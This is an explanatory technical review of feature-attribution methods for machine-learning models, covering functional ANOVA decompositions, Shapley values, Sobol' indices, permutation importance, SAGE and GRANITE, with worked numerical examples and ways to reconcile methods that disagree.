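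Chen and colleagues' distinction resolves much of the dispute, because the two sides' examples mostly concern different questions. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. The distinction also leaves open how to estimate the conditional averages. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model that fills in missing features or a network that predicts the value function directly. The second is faster and more stable but less flexible.

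### Decompositions designed for correlated features

Other researchers changed the definition of the components instead of choosing between the two imputations. They wanted a decomposition that uses only the data's real distribution but does not create an interaction in a model such as x1 + x2.

In the account by Ferrere and colleagues, the principle comes from Stone's 1994 work, and Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007 under the name generalised functional ANOVA. All the components must add up to the model, and each one must satisfy hierarchical orthogonality:

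E[f_S(X)·g(X_T)] = 0

for every set T that is smaller than S and contained in it, and for every function g of the features in T. An interaction between x1 and x2 must therefore average zero at every value of x1 and at every value of x2. Anything that a function of one feature could capture goes into a main effect. The main effects of different features may still be correlated with each other, which the classical decomposition for independent features does not allow.

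For x1 + x2, the components x1 and x2 satisfy these conditions, so the interaction is zero. A feature the model ignores also has a component of zero, because a decomposition without it already meets every condition. Both conclusions require the decomposition to be unique. Chastaing and colleagues (2012) and later Il Idrissi and colleagues (2025) showed that a unique decomposition exists under various assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

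The terms of the new decomposition can differ from the terms in a model's formula. For the small model with a correlation of 0.5, the main effects at (1, 2) are about 2.62 for x1 and 2.95 for x2, and the interaction is only 0.43. Because x1 and x2 tend to rise together, functions of the separate features can reproduce much of x1·x2². Dividing the interaction equally gives attributions of 2.83 and 3.17, which lie between the marginal and conditional Shapley values. The 2.95 is not the effect of changing x2 alone, which is zero when x1 is 0.

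Proving that the components exist does not provide a way to compute them. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit solution for features with a limited number of categories. Each component combines functions that take the values 1, −1 and 0, divided by the probability of the categories involved. This division cancels the probability weights in the average, so the positive and negative values sum to zero.

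In the earlier example of fever and cough, 40 percent of patients have both symptoms, 40 percent have neither, 10 percent have only a fever and 10 percent have only a cough. The model predicts 80 only for patients with both. The interaction must be proportional to 1/0.4 = 2.5 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and to −1/0.1 = −10 for patients with just one. Reproducing the model's predictions requires multiplying these values by 3.2, which gives interactions of 8 and −32. Among patients with fever, 80 percent also have a cough, so the interaction averages 0.8·8 − 0.2·32 = 0, as required.

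For a patient with both symptoms, the three decompositions are:

| Decomposition | Constant | Fever | Cough | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Conditional | 32 | 32 | 32 | −16 |
| Generalised | 32 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

Splitting the interaction equally between fever and cough gives each an attribution of 24 in every row. These attributions alone don't show that the interaction is large and positive in one decomposition and negative in another.

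With categorical features, the decomposition is unique only if every combination of categories has a positive probability. The exact calculation is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations, and 14 yes-or-no features already exceed that limit. For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues use only the combinations that occur in the data. Several decompositions may then fit equally well, and their method favours those with main effects and small interactions. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, for example, the model's dependence on x1 could be assigned to either feature, depending on the choice of building blocks.

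Ferrere and colleagues' later paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extends the approach to continuous features. It uses polynomials divided by the probability density of the features involved. They prove that these functions form a Riesz basis, which means that any model with finite variance can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way, and that a small change in the model's outputs causes only a limited change in the coefficients. Computing the decomposition then means estimating those coefficients from data, much as in a regression. Their estimator is a proof of concept, and they leave open how quickly it converges to the right answer as the data grow.

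The theorem requires every feature to lie in a bounded range and every combination of values to have a density above some positive minimum. Normal distributions don't meet this condition, although we could work out the small model directly. Data in which some combinations are impossible, such as an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job, also don't meet it.

For tree ensembles, Bénard's TreeHFD (2025) estimates the generalised decomposition from a data sample, whereas an earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues (2020) needed the data's probability density as an input. Ferrere and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that TreeHFD is practical only for shallow trees and cannot handle regions without data, because it assumes that every leaf contains data.

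Very strong correlation can make the attributed effects unstable even when the decomposition is unique. If x2 is almost exactly twice x1, the models x1 and x2/2 give nearly the same output for every realistic input, but the generalised decomposition assigns the whole effect to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. A small error in estimating the model's outputs could therefore move a large effect from one feature to the other, and the data would contain little evidence to correct the mistake.

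## Does the same account hold for a feature's importance across a whole dataset?

Averaging local attributions over a dataset doesn't give a global measure of importance, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the features of the model F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² are independent and standard normal. The marginal Shapley values of x1 and x2 then both average to zero over the data, although the model uses both features.

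Fumagalli and colleagues keep the value function F_S(x), the model's output when only the features in S are known, and define two games that summarise it over the whole dataset. The global sensitivity game uses its variance:

v(S) = Var[F_S(X)].

The global risk game uses the negative expected loss:

v(S) = −E[ℓ(F_S(X), Y)].

Y is the true outcome, and ℓ is a loss function such as the squared error. The minus sign means that better predictions give a higher value. Features have pure, partial and full effects in both games, as they do for a single prediction.

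### Influence on predictions and contribution to accuracy

A feature can strongly affect a model's predictions without improving them. Suppose the outcome Y equals x1, but a badly trained model predicts x1 + x2, where x2 is noise. Both features are again independent and standard normal.

| Known features | Output F_S | Variance of F_S | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | x1 | 1 | 0 |
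| x2 | x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding x2 raises both the variance and the error by 1, whether or not x1 is already known. The pure, partial and full effects of x2 are therefore all 1 in the sensitivity game and −1 in the risk game. An auditor checking whether the model responds to x2 needs the sensitivity value, while an engineer deciding whether x2 helps the model needs the risk value.

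### Dividing the variance

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when features are independent, the Möbius transform of the sensitivity game gives exactly the variances of the functional ANOVA components. In the small model, the main effect of x1 is 3·x1, with variance 9. The main effect of x2 is zero, and the interaction x1·(x2² − 1) has variance 2, so the output's variance is 9 + 2 = 11.

Engineers who study computer simulations had been dividing variance in this way for years, to find out which uncertain inputs make the output uncertain. As *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) recounts, Sobol' introduced variance indices in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli proposed the total index in 1996 because the first-order index leaves out interactions. Art Owen added a version based on the Shapley value in 2014, now known as Shapley effects. All three measures are shares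 of the output's variance:

| Measure | Variance it counts for a feature | Effect | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | Its main effect | Pure | 9/11 | 0 | 9/11 |
| Shapley effect | Its main effect and an equal share of each interaction | Partial | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Total Sobol' index | Its main effect and all of each interaction | Full | 1 | 2/11 | 13/11 |

The total index shows that fixing x2 at its average would change the predictions. Someone who saw only the first-order index might expect them to stay the same. Song, Nelson and Staum point out in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that neither the first-order nor the total Sobol' indices have to sum to the whole variance, whereas Owen's measure always does for independent features.

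Owen also proved that the Shapley effect lies between the other two measures. Those take far less computation, so they are a quick way to find out roughly how large it is. If they are close together, the Shapley effect may not be worth computing.

Similar measures exist for groups and interactions. In the earlier model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, each of the five terms has a variance of 1 if the features are independent and standard normal. For the pair x1 and x2:

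- The closed Sobol' index counts the terms that use only members of the pair. This is the pure joint effect, with 3/5 of the variance.
- The total Sobol' index counts every term that uses at least one member. This is the full joint effect, with 4/5.
- The superset measure, which Hooker introduced in 2004, counts the terms that use both members, including x1·x2·x3. This is the full interaction effect, with a variance of 2.

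The pure interaction effect counts only the x1·x2 term, which has a variance of 1. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic divides this variance by the variance of F_S for the pair, which is 3, giving 1/3. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* extends Owen's partial effect to interactions.

### What correlation does to the variance

Fumagalli and colleagues show that when features are correlated, the Möbius transform also contains covariances between components. It assigns the covariance between two components to the set that combines their features, so the covariance between the main effects of x1 and x2 becomes part of the interaction between x1 and x2.

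The earlier model x1 + x2, again with a correlation of 0.5, shows how much this matters. Its output has a variance of 3. With conditional imputation, the main effects are 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2, each with a variance of 2.25. The component for the pair is −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, with a variance of 0.75. Its entry in the sensitivity game is

0.75 + 2.25 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5.

The 2.25 comes from the covariance between the two main effects, and each −2.25 comes from the covariance between one main effect and the pair's component. Each covariance counts twice, as it does in the variance of any sum. The result is negative, so it can't be a share of the variance. The first-order indices are 0.75 each, but the total indices are 0.25 each. When features are independent, a total index is never smaller than the first-order index. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns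 that Sobol' indices for dependent features no longer represent percentages of explained variance.

Shapley effects avoid some of these problems. In this example, both Shapley effects are 0.5. With conditional imputation, learning another feature never lowers the variance of F_S, so marginal contributions, and therefore Shapley effects, are never negative. The effects also still sum to one. Owen and Prieur (2017) argue in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that the Shapley value removes the conceptual problems that dependence causes for ANOVA-based measures.

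Like local conditional attributions, though, Shapley effects can credit a feature that the model ignores. If a model returns x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the Shapley effect of x2 is 0.9²/2, or about 0.41. A Shapley effect near zero is more informative because, according to the lecture slides *Introduction to Global Sensibility Analysis*, it means that the feature contributes little to the variance, whether through interactions or through its dependence on other features. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes another way to divide the variance among dependent features.

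In the small model, a correlation of 0.5 raises the output variance from 11 to 16 and changes the Shapley effects from 91 and 9 percent to 65 and 35 percent.

### Measuring importance by error

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. The method shuffles one column of the data, so that each record gets another record's value, and measures how much the model's error increases. Fumagalli and colleagues classify permutation importance as a full effect in the risk game with marginal imputation. Conditional feature importance replaces the value with one that is plausible given the record's other features, so it is the full effect in the same game with conditional imputation.

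SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) is the partial effect. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines it as the Shapley value of the reduction in expected loss, which makes it the average, over the data, of local Shapley values for the loss. The paper defines SAGE with conditional imputation but uses marginal imputation in practice, so the software can compute a different quantity from the one defined when features are correlated.

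Covert and colleagues had already sorted global methods into groups much like the pure, partial and full effects: methods that test each feature by itself, methods that remove one feature at a time, and methods that consider all sets of features. They point out that the first group underestimates features that are useful only in combination, and that the second can make two perfectly correlated features both seem unimportant.

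For an optimal model, the two global games give the same effects. Covert and colleagues prove that under squared error, if the model predicts the average outcome given each input, knowing S reduces the loss by exactly the variance of F_S with conditional imputation. If Y = F(X) in the small model with independent features, the error is 11 with no features, 2 with x1, 11 with x2 and 0 with both. The SAGE values are therefore 10 for x1 and 1 for x2, the same as the Shapley effects before dividing by the total variance of 11.

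When a model makes mistakes, SAGE can show which feature has become harmful. Covert and colleagues trained a model on bank marketing data and then shifted the month in the test records by one. The SAGE value for the month fell well below its value on correctly coded data, which pointed to the corrupted column. A measure based only on variance might miss the problem because it does not compare predictions with outcomes.

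They also tested whether a method's scores predict how useful a set of features is. They retrained models on several thousand sets of features and correlated each model's performance with the summed importance of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of five datasets, but its lead was tiny. On images of handwritten digits, its correlation was 0.4868, compared with 0.4855 for permutation importance. On breast cancer data, testing each feature separately had a higher correlation than SAGE (0.8718 compared with 0.8611). The experiment gives little reason to prefer SAGE to permutation importance for this purpose. Feature ablation, which retrains the model without each feature in turn, did far worse. Its correlation on the digits was −0.4536, because losing one pixel hardly affects a retrained model.

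None of these scores is guaranteed to identify the best set of features to keep. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the total Sobol' index to any loss function and describes it as suitable for selecting variables. But if two features are exact copies, each has a total index of zero, and deleting both could remove essential information. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection either.

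### Shuffling a feature and averaging it out

Permutation importance doesn't quite match its place in the framework. The value function averages the model's predictions over many replacement values, and the risk game then computes the loss of that average. Permutation importance instead computes a loss for each prediction made with shuffled values, then averages the losses.

In the small model with independent features and Y = F(X), the original error is zero. Averaging out x2 changes the prediction to 3·x1, which differs from the outcome by x1·(x2² − 1). The mean squared error is 2, the same as the full effect. If we shuffle x2 instead, each record gets an independent value x2', and the error becomes x1·(x2² − x2'²). Both x2² and x2'² have a variance of 2, so the mean squared error is 4.

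Shuffling x1 gives 22 instead of 11, so the ranking is the same. This doubling occurs whenever the features are independent, the loss is squared error and the model is correct apart from random noise. Half of the increase in loss is then the variance counted by the total Sobol' index. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also makes this connection for independent features.

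For a flawed model, the difference can change the conclusion. The earlier model predicts x1 + x2 when the outcome is x1. Shuffling x2 replaces one noise value with another, so the error stays at 1 and the importance is 0. Averaging out x2 removes the noise and reduces the error to 0, which gives an importance of −1. Someone relying on permutation importance would conclude that x2 is harmless, although it causes all of the model's error.

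With squared error, the importance from shuffling equals the importance from averaging plus the variance of the prediction over the replacement values. Averaging the predictions from several replacements before scoring reduces the gap. For x2 in the small model, one replacement gives an importance of 4, two give 3, ten give 2.2, and the result approaches 2 as the number of replacements grows. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) links conditional importance to the total Sobol' index and proposes a more general version, Sobol-CPI, with a correction for bias.

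Correlation among features causes a separate problem for permutation importance. *MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that, for random forests, the measure approaches a sum of three terms as the amount of data grows. Two are related to Sobol' indices, but the third increases with the dependence among the features. The paper also finds that the main software packages define the measure differently. It proposes an alternative, Sobol-MDA, which estimates how much accuracy a forest would lose if it were retrained without the feature.

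### House prices in California

Fumagalli and colleagues applied the sensitivity game, with marginal imputation, to a tree ensemble that predicts median house prices in California districts. Latitude and longitude had strong pure effects. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly because of its interactions with latitude and longitude. A ranking by first-order indices would put median income near the bottom, even though removing it would considerably change how the predictions vary.

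Latitude and longitude had a negative pure interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy, but this is doubtful with marginal imputation. For a model that adds two standard normal features, the interaction in the sensitivity game is twice their correlation. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 are largely redundant, yet their interaction is +1.8. At a correlation of −0.9, it is −1.8 because their contributions tend to cancel. Latitude and longitude are negatively correlated in California because the state stretches from north-west to south-east. Part of their negative interaction may therefore come from cancellation.

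The risk game gave different results on the same data, though for a neural network instead of a tree ensemble. Latitude and longitude had negative pure effects but a strong positive interaction, so knowing only one of them made the predictions worse than knowing neither. Marginal imputation can produce this result by combining coordinates from different places. For example, the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco give a point in the Pacific Ocean. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore advise caution when interpreting the risk game's pure effects for complex models if the imputation breaks the dependence between features.

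## How can one choose between methods, or make them agree?

Two methods that measure different quantities will usually give different answers, so it helps to decide what to measure before running either. Fumagalli and colleagues offer four questions for this:

1. Does the explanation concern one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
2. Should it describe single features, groups of features, or interactions?
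3. Which imputation should fill in missing features: baseline, marginal or conditional?
4. How much of each interaction should count: none of it (pure), a share (partial) or all of it (full)?

Two hypothetical cases show where the answers lead.

### Does a credit model use the postcode?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses applicants' postcodes. This question concerns a single feature and the model's general behaviour. The auditor should choose marginal imputation, because conditional imputation can credit a postcode that the model doesn't use but that predicts income. The auditor should also measure the full effect, because a postcode that matters only in combination with other features can have a pure effect of zero.

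The sensitivity game is the better fit of the two global games because the question is about the model's predictions, not their accuracy. Together, these answers lead to the total Sobol' index with marginal imputation.

With correlated features, even this index can be zero for a feature that the model uses. Take the model x1 + x2, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5. The output has a variance of 1. When only x1 is known, the averaged output is x1, which also has a variance of 1, so the total index of x2 is zero.

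ICE curves, which are also full effects, avoid this problem because they show each applicant separately. In this model, every curve for x2 slopes upwards. If the postcode's curves are flat for a large and varied sample of applicants, the auditor has good evidence that the model does not use it. One applicant is not enough, because in the earlier example where either savings or a guarantor was sufficient, removing the savings changed nothing for an applicant who had both. If several fields record where someone lives, the auditor should also vary them together.

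### Which measurements carry information about a diagnosis?

The choices differ for a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements help predict a disease. The risk game is appropriate because the outcome matters. Conditional imputation is appropriate because a measurement can be informative even if the model relies on a close substitute.

The fourth answer depends on what the researcher plans to do. Suppose two blood tests always give identical results, and knowing either one reduces the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.10:

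| Effect | Each test's importance | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.15 | Which test to run if only one is possible |
| Partial (SAGE) | 0.075 | How to divide the total improvement among the tests |
| Full (conditional feature importance) | 0 | Which single test to drop if all the others remain |

To find out which measurements carry information, the researcher should start with the pure effects. SAGE is an alternative if the importances need to add up, but the researcher must check which imputation the software uses. With either method, the importances describe the disease only as well as the model predicts it.

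For tabular models, Sarpong and Commey recommend the simpler default of reporting Shapley values from interventional TreeSHAP, and also discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. This is reasonable for describing how a tree ensemble used an applicant's record. It suits the two cases above less well, because the auditor needs full effects and the researcher needs conditional imputation.

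### What the answers cost

The fourth answer also greatly affects the amount of computation. A pure or full effect needs two values of the game for one feature, or 2^s for an interaction among s features, while an exact Shapley value generally needs all 2^d. Each value takes one model run with baseline imputation, but many with marginal or conditional imputation.

With 20 features and 500 background records, computing the full marginal effects of every feature on one prediction takes about 10,000 model runs, while computing exact marginal Shapley values takes more than 500 million. A global explanation repeats these calculations for many records, although Fumagalli and colleagues point out that different explanations can reuse the same game values.

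Methods that use the model's internals can need much less computation. Sarpong and Commey report that Integrated Gradients takes one forward and backward pass for each point on the path, so 50 points take 50 passes, however many features there are. TreeSHAP's computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

### Recent ways to reduce the cost

One way to avoid the 2^d values is to build the decomposition into the model. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process that is a sum of orthogonal functional ANOVA components. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training records, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

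The model measures the similarity of two records on a set of features by multiplying one number per feature. This makes it possible to add up all interactions of a given size without listing them. If three features have similarities a, b and c, the total over their pairs is

ab + ac + bc = ½·[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)].

Newton's identities extend this shortcut to larger sets. An interaction's Shapley share depends only on its size, so the method needs just one total per size. Mohammadi and colleagues put the running time at n·d² steps, where n is the number of training records. From their description of the recursion, this appears to be the time for each feature, so explaining all d features would take up to d times as long, which is still far below exponential growth.

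With 22 features, the new method took 0.62 seconds, while the direct calculation took more than 2,600. With 25 features, the direct calculation did not finish within five hours, but the new method handled 100 features in a few seconds. It also gives the uncertainty of each attribution, so a user can see whether the difference between two features' attributions is reliable.

These values are exact for a game that assigns each set of features the sum of the components that use only those features. This amounts to drawing every missing feature independently, so with correlated data the results can differ from both marginal and conditional Shapley values. The method also cannot explain an existing neural network or tree ensemble.

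In *STRIDE*, Ko (2025) proposes a method for already-trained models. It builds flexible functions of single features and selected pairs, makes the pair functions orthogonal to the simpler ones, and fits them all to the model's outputs in one regression. The fitted components give Shapley-style attributions without a search through every set of features.

On ten tabular datasets, the method typically explained random forests about three times as fast as TreeSHAP, though it was slower on one. Its components explained between 81 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the forests' outputs. The lowest figure was for the dataset with the most features, 90, where the rank correlation with TreeSHAP was only about 0.55. Ko attributes this low agreement to weak signals in the data, but the approximation may also be partly responsible, because the fitted components left 19 percent of the variance unexplained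 there and include no interactions among three or more features.

Language models pose a harder problem because a prompt can contain hundreds of words. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that hides different sets of words and looks for the few interactions that account for most of the change in output. It uses a Fourier transform instead of the Möbius transform, which can amplify noise. If each game value has an independent random error of about 0.01, the Möbius coefficient for a set of ten words has an error of about 0.32, because it adds and subtracts 1,024 values. A Fourier coefficient averages the values, with plus and minus signs, so the errors do not build up. One can still derive ordinary interactions from the fitted function.

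This works only if a small number of interactions dominate. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites theoretical work that supports this assumption for transformers, the networks behind most language models. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and is about as faithful as SPEX, but needs only a tenth of the model calls. The same paper warns that the complex word combinations these methods find are still hard for researchers to interpret.

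### Dividing the data into regions where methods agree

Sometimes one can find conditions under which the choice of method hardly matters. Pure, partial and full effects agree if there are no interactions, and marginal and conditional imputation agree if the features are independent. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into regions where one of these conditions is closer to being true, then explains the model separately in each region.

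They describe every explanation as the result of three operators, which correspond to choices in the list above. The masking operator is the imputation, the behaviour operator sets the game, and the interaction operator selects a pure, partial or full effect.

Their first theorem concerns two explanations that differ only in the last operator. For feature i, the difference between them is

φi − φi' = Σ w_S·m(S),

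where S runs over all sets of two or more features that include i, and m(S) is the Möbius transform of the game. The weight w_S is the difference between the shares that the two methods assign. For an interaction among s features, it is 1 between a full and a pure effect, and 1 − 1/s between a full effect and a Shapley value. In F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0), occlusion exceeds the Shapley value by 6 − 4 = 2 for x1 and by 4 − 2 = 2 for x2. Each difference is half of the interaction of 4.

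Another theorem concerns explanations of a prediction that differ only in using conditional instead of marginal imputation. The difference comes from a game with the values

δ(S) = E[(w − 1)·F(x_S, X_-S)],

where the average uses marginal imputation. Here w is the probability of the replacement values given the known features, divided by their overall probability. In the earlier lending example, half of all applicants live in the north, but nine in ten of those who earn 60,000 do. This makes w equal to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the north and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the south. The average is 0.5·0.8·700 − 0.5·0.8·600 = 40, which is the gap between the conditional score of 690 and the marginal score of 650. If income and postcode were independent, w would always be 1 and the gap would disappear.

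Herbinger and colleagues assume rather than show that disagreement arises solely from imputation and interactions. They fix the game and the type of effect, then define disagreement as a difference caused by the masking or interaction operator. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even with the same baseline, because Integrated Gradients splits interactions between features according to their exponents. Their definition excludes this disagreement, along with differences caused by changing LIME's kernel width.

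### How regions change an explanation

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the method with the model

F(X) = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4.

X1 follows a standard normal distribution. X2 and X3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Given X3, X4 follows a normal distribution with mean X3 and variance 1. The other features are independent.

Across the whole population, the pure marginal effect of X1 is zero because X2 is positive as often as it is negative. Its full effect is 3·x1·x2. If we divide the data by X2, both effects become 3·x1 where X2 = 1 and −3·x1 where X2 = −1. Dividing by X3 similarly removes the difference between marginal and conditional imputation for X4. For the input (1, 1, 1, 2), with a prediction of 8, the calculations give:

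| Attribution | Whole population | Region with X2 = 1 and X3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, pure, marginal | 0 | 3 |
| X1, full, marginal | 3 | 3 |
| X2, full, marginal | 3 | 0 |
| X4, pure, marginal | 4 | 2 |
| X4, pure, conditional | 4.96 | 2 |

The methods agree within the region partly because the comparison has changed. The average prediction is 0 in the whole population and 3 in the region, so the attributions now have to account for a difference of 5 instead of 8. X2 gets an attribution of 0 because everyone in the region has the same value of X2, even though X2 determines whether X1 raises or lowers the output. Anyone who reports a regional explanation has to state the region too, because an auditor who saw only the attributions might conclude that the model ignores X2.

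### How GRANITE finds the regions

The algorithm builds a decision tree whose leaves are the regions:

1. Take N records. For every feature and every pair of records, replace the feature's value in one record with its value in the other, and run the model. This takes about d·N² runs, or 10 million for ten features and 1,000 records.
2. For each feature, try up to B places to split the data. Calculate how much the two chosen explanations disagree within each part, using the stored outputs.
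3. Keep the split that leaves the least total disagreement.
4. Repeat within each part until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the parts become too small.
5. Remove splits that reduce disagreement too little to justify another region.

The algorithm saves computation by comparing only pure and full effects when it targets interactions. Herbinger and colleagues note that reducing the difference between these effects also brings both closer to the Shapley value.

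Several earlier methods are special cases of GRANITE. VINE (2019) groups similar ICE curves, and CohEx (2025) groups similar SHAP values, but these groups can be hard to describe. REPID (2022), GADGET (2024) and FD-Trees (2024) use decision trees to reduce interactions, so each region has a simple description such as "working days after 7 a.m.". Transformation trees (2023) instead reduce the dependence between features. GRANITE can reduce both interactions and dependence, and extends this to groups of features and to the sensitivity game.

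### Results on bicycle rentals

The main experiment used hourly rental counts from the Capital Bikeshare bicycle-sharing system in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted demand from ten time and weather features. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The average curve for the whole dataset mixed these two patterns, but dividing the data into working days and other days separated them.

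The researchers measured how much disagreement remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without any regions. For a boosted tree ensemble, the averages over five repetitions were:

| Methods compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Permutation importance and pure risk | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| M plot and partial dependence | 36 | 16 | 11 |
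| Conditional and permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. With eight regions or fewer, most of the measured disagreement disappeared for all three models. However, the algorithm built a separate partition for each row to reduce the disagreement in that row, so the experiment does not show that one set of eight regions would reconcile all the methods at once. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement may need many splits.

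Regions work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. They are less efficient for smooth interactions. If the features are independent and x2 is spread evenly over a range, cutting that range into k equal regions leaves 1/k² of the variance of the interaction x1·x2. Ten regions leave only 1 percent, but the reader then has to compare ten explanations.

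One remedy is to keep pairwise interactions in the explanation and remove only those among three or more features. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with a model that returns x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 is at least 0, and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise. A single split at x3 = 0 was enough, because each side then contains one main effect and one pairwise interaction.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

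An earlier approach, unlike GRANITE, changes the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict accurately and to produce similar attributions under two methods, Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients. They measured similarity with a mixture of two correlations, one between the attributions themselves and one between their rankings. A parameter λ set the weight of agreement relative to accuracy.

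On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent on unseen records. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Across all three datasets, accuracy fell as agreement rose, though the networks still outperformed a linear model.

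The training also made the networks more nearly linear, but that does not fully explain why agreement improved. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement. This makes sense if Integrated Gradients includes its usual multiplication by each feature's distance from the baseline, because the two methods can then rank features differently even for a linear model.

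Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless attributions. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among the five most important. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8 percent of the time with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with agreement training, compared with more than 98 percent for random rankings. This shows that the rankings hadn't become random, but not that the methods ranked the real features correctly.

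Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. In the flood-mapping study, three filling rules gave similar maps that all missed what the network relied on most. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements with it. Their method cannot settle a dispute about a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. A lender that retrained its network this way would still not know why the old one had refused an applicant.

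### Investigating a disagreement

Better reporting would make many disagreements easier to trace. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use local attributions:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the attributions; the baseline or reference distribution |
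| The method | The value function or perturbation distribution; the path or the way of sampling sets of features; the axioms that hold and those that do not; the approximation settings, random seeds and uncertainty |
| The evidence | The result of a randomisation check; at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability; the known failure modes that apply |

They also propose a protocol for cases where two methods disagree:

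1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the log-odds, and use the same features, such as superpixels.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget, such as more samples or more points on the path.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained the difference.

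The protocol would catch many of the conflicts in earlier sections, but it omits the fourth question of Fumagalli and colleagues. Suppose one analyst explains the small model at (1, 2) with occlusion and gets 6 and 4, while another uses Shapley values and gets 4 and 2. Both explain the same output with the same features and the baseline (0, 0), and both calculate exactly. Under the protocol, this would count as a substantive disagreement. Yet both analysts would accept that x1 has a main effect of 2 and that the interaction is 4. They differ only in how much of the interaction they credit to each feature. Analysts should therefore compare those shares before the last step.

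## What does the unification leave unexplained, and can its attributions be trusted?

The four questions from Fumagalli and colleagues determine which quantity a feature-based explanation should measure, but they do not cover every kind of explanation. Even an exact attribution can leave the user's question unanswered.

### What functional ANOVA leaves out

Fumagalli and colleagues exclude counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. A refused applicant might learn, for example, that an income of 65,000 would have been enough. Such an explanation doesn't divide the prediction among features, and it can't be determined from the components at one input. At (1, 2) with the baseline (0, 0), the small model F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² and the earlier model H(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 2·x1·x2 have the same components. But lowering the output from 6 to 4 by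 changing only x2 requires reducing x2 to about 1.41 in F and to 1 in H.

As mentioned earlier, the framework also doesn't fully cover LIME because of its distance weighting.

Another gap is removal by retraining, which means training a new model without the feature instead of filling in its value. Suppose two columns of a table contain the same measurement and the model uses only the first. Marginal imputation of the first column makes the model's predictions worse by removing that information. A model retrained without that column would use the second one and predict just as well. The existing model therefore depends on the first column, even though the task can be done without it.

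Fumagalli and colleagues leave retraining to future work. Retraining still gives a value for every set of features, so Bordt and von Luxburg's general theorem provides a decomposition. But its components describe the training procedure as well as the model the user asked about.

The framework also takes the value function as given, but in practice people estimate marginal and conditional averages from samples. Fumagalli and colleagues do not address the resulting errors. Two analysts who answer all four questions the same way can still get different rankings, especially with conditional imputation, because they may model the dependence among features differently.

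### Other ways to unify the methods

Covert and colleagues sort 26 removal-based explanation methods by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Their companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), points out that every removal-based method relies on a set function, which gives each set of features a number. This is the same object as an explanation game.

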